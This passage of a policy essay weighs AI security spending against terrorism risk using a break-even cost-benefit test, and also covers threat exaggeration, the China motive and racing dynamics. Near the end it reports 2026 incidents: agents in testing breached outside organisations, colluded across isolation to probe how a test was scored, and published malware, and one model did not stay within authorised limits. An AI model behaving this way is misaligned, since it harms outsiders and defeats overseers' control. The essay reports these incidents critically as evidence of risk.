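Some people reject this kind of calculation for extreme catastrophes. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that when very large losses are possible and there is little evidence about how likely they are, the result depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions about the worst cases. The table has the same problem. A reader who puts the yearly probability of a $10 trillion attack at 1 percent will approve a programme that a reader who puts it at 0.1 percent will reject, and no available evidence can settle which is right.

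The test also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $10 trillion as equal to the certain loss of $100 billion. Many people would pay more than $100 billion to avoid that chance, because a society might not recover from the larger loss. Mueller and Stewart reply that officials who spend public money should be roughly neutral about risk, since the same money could save more lives elsewhere. They acknowledge that a study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested counting deaths from terrorism at twice the usual value. Doubling the value of each life would at most halve the required probability, so a programme that fails the test by a factor of ten would still fail.

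Ignoring probability also causes problems. In 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon, the government had to act as if it were true. Mueller and Stewart calculated that the $75 billion increase would break even only if al-Qaeda had at least a 3.3 percent chance each year of setting off a nuclear bomb in a crowded city, which is much harder than possessing one. They also quote Bruce Schneier's objection that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. For example, someone who imagines terrorists using AI to start an epidemic can demand more investment in AI, while someone who imagines an AI system escaping human control can demand that investment stop.

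The unknown probability matters less when a government is choosing between two measures against the same attack. The probability and the loss are the same for both, so the choice depends only on each measure's cost and the share of the risk it removes. A government can conclude that outbreak detection defends against biological attacks better than a data centre does without knowing how likely such an attack is. But the comparison doesn't show how much to spend in total.

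### Do officials and companies exaggerate the threat?

Officials have political reasons to overstate the danger of terrorism. Mueller and Stewart cite the journalist James Fallows, who pointed out that nobody can prove a politician wrong for supporting more security spending. If no attack follows, the politician can say the spending worked, and if one does, that the country needs to spend more. A politician who proposes cuts will get the blame for any later attack. Supporters of a national lead in AI can likewise credit it for every year without a catastrophe.

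Some past estimates of the terrorist threat were clearly exaggerated. Soon after the attacks of 2001, intelligence estimates put as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives inside the United States. By 2005, the FBI and other agencies had found no true al-Qaeda sleeper cells there. By Mueller and Stewart's count, Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States in the twelve years after the attacks.

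The Department of Homeland Security also used a scoring method that could give a high score to a target unlikely to be attacked. It often gave each potential target up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added them. A target that nobody would ever attack could score 80 out of 100. If the Department had multiplied the likelihood by the loss, as the break-even test does, the score would have been zero. People who argue for AI investment often make a similar mistake by describing how bad an attack would be and barely discussing how likely it is.

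AI companies can also gain from alarm, but that doesn't make their warnings false, and sceptics make mistakes too. In 2011 Mueller and Stewart dismissed a 1996 prediction that some terrorist groups would almost certainly use weapons of mass destruction. A few years later the Islamic State was making poor-quality mustard gas. The 2016 Orlando attack killed 49 people, more than twice as many as Islamist terrorists had killed in the United States in the twelve years Mueller and Stewart counted.

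A warning deserves more trust when the person giving it loses something by doing so or when an independent tester has confirmed it. A company's warning about its model's hacking ability is therefore more credible if the company delays a profitable release because of it than if the company cites it in a request for public money. British and American government testers have confirmed that models' hacking skills are improving quickly, but no comparable test has confirmed that a model can take an untrained group from an idea to a working biological weapon.

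### Is the spending really about China?

Another criticism is that advocates cite terrorists to win support for spending aimed at China. American budget documents show little sign of this. In the 2027 request, the Department of War says its AI projects will help it "stay ahead of our adversaries" and does not mention terrorists or rogue states in that section. The phrase "rogue adversaries" appears under missile defence. Speakers in political debate are more likely to substitute one threat for another, as when Barrett moved from Russia and China to rogue states in his questions to the Canadian committee.

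Supporters can reply that one lead in AI may serve both purposes. A model that finds flaws in a power company's software protects the company from both Chinese and North Korean hackers. It then makes sense to count both benefits, as long as nobody uses the whole cost to justify a second programme against the other threat.

Staying ahead of China and protecting the public from terrorists can require different decisions. To compete with China, a government might keep its best models secret and concentrate its computing power in a few military centres. But it would want hospitals, volunteer software developers and allied countries to have good tools quickly if its aim were to protect the public from terrorists. The two purposes also conflict over open-weight models, which the AI Action Plan encourages even though terrorists can use them.

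Even if China were not a rival, the government would still want to screen DNA orders and repair hospital software. It would have much less reason to subsidise chip factories, because terrorists and North Korea are unlikely to cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan.

### Does racing make AI more dangerous?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous. This can make countries more suspicious and less willing to cooperate, even if nobody is racing yet. It can also help start a real race, in which developers have reason to neglect safety to save time.

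Supporters of the spending usually reply that if one country holds back, another may take the lead. This argument is somewhat persuasive about China but barely applies to terrorists, who are not developing frontier models and could not take the lead even if every American company stopped work.

In 2026 developers' own AI agents attacked outside organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

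Anthropic disclosed similar failures, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Three of its models broke into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. One of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

These incidents did far less damage than the attacks in the break-even examples, and there is no proof that competition caused them, though a developer in less of a hurry might have checked its tests more carefully. They do show that a leading developer can lose control of its agents and harm outsiders without any terrorist involvement. A country that pays for faster development therefore has to count this risk as a cost. If the extra speed raised the yearly chance of a $10 trillion accident by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss would rise by $10 billion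 a year, as much as the programme in the example costs. The programme would then break even only if the probability of a $1 trillion terrorist attack were 10 percent, instead of 5 percent.

The incidents led some companies to slow down. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. That month Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit such evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide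 slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

How much ground a country would lose by pausing depends on the length of the pause. Two weeks is only about 7 to 12 percent of the four-to-seven-month lag of open-weight models in hacking. The loss also depends on how much other developers copy. If Chinese companies rely heavily on American advances, a pause in the United States would slow them too, and dangerous abilities would reach terrorists later. If they advance independently, they would catch up during a long pause, but then a national lead also does more to delay rogue actors. So an advocate can't consistently claim both that Chinese companies depend on copying American models and that they would race ahead if American companies paused.

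A year-long pause would be much riskier for the United States, because it would last longer than the current lag, and it would probably require an agreement with China. The two governments have made a small start. In September 2026, after a summit between their presidents, the United States announced a channel for exchanging information about AI incidents.
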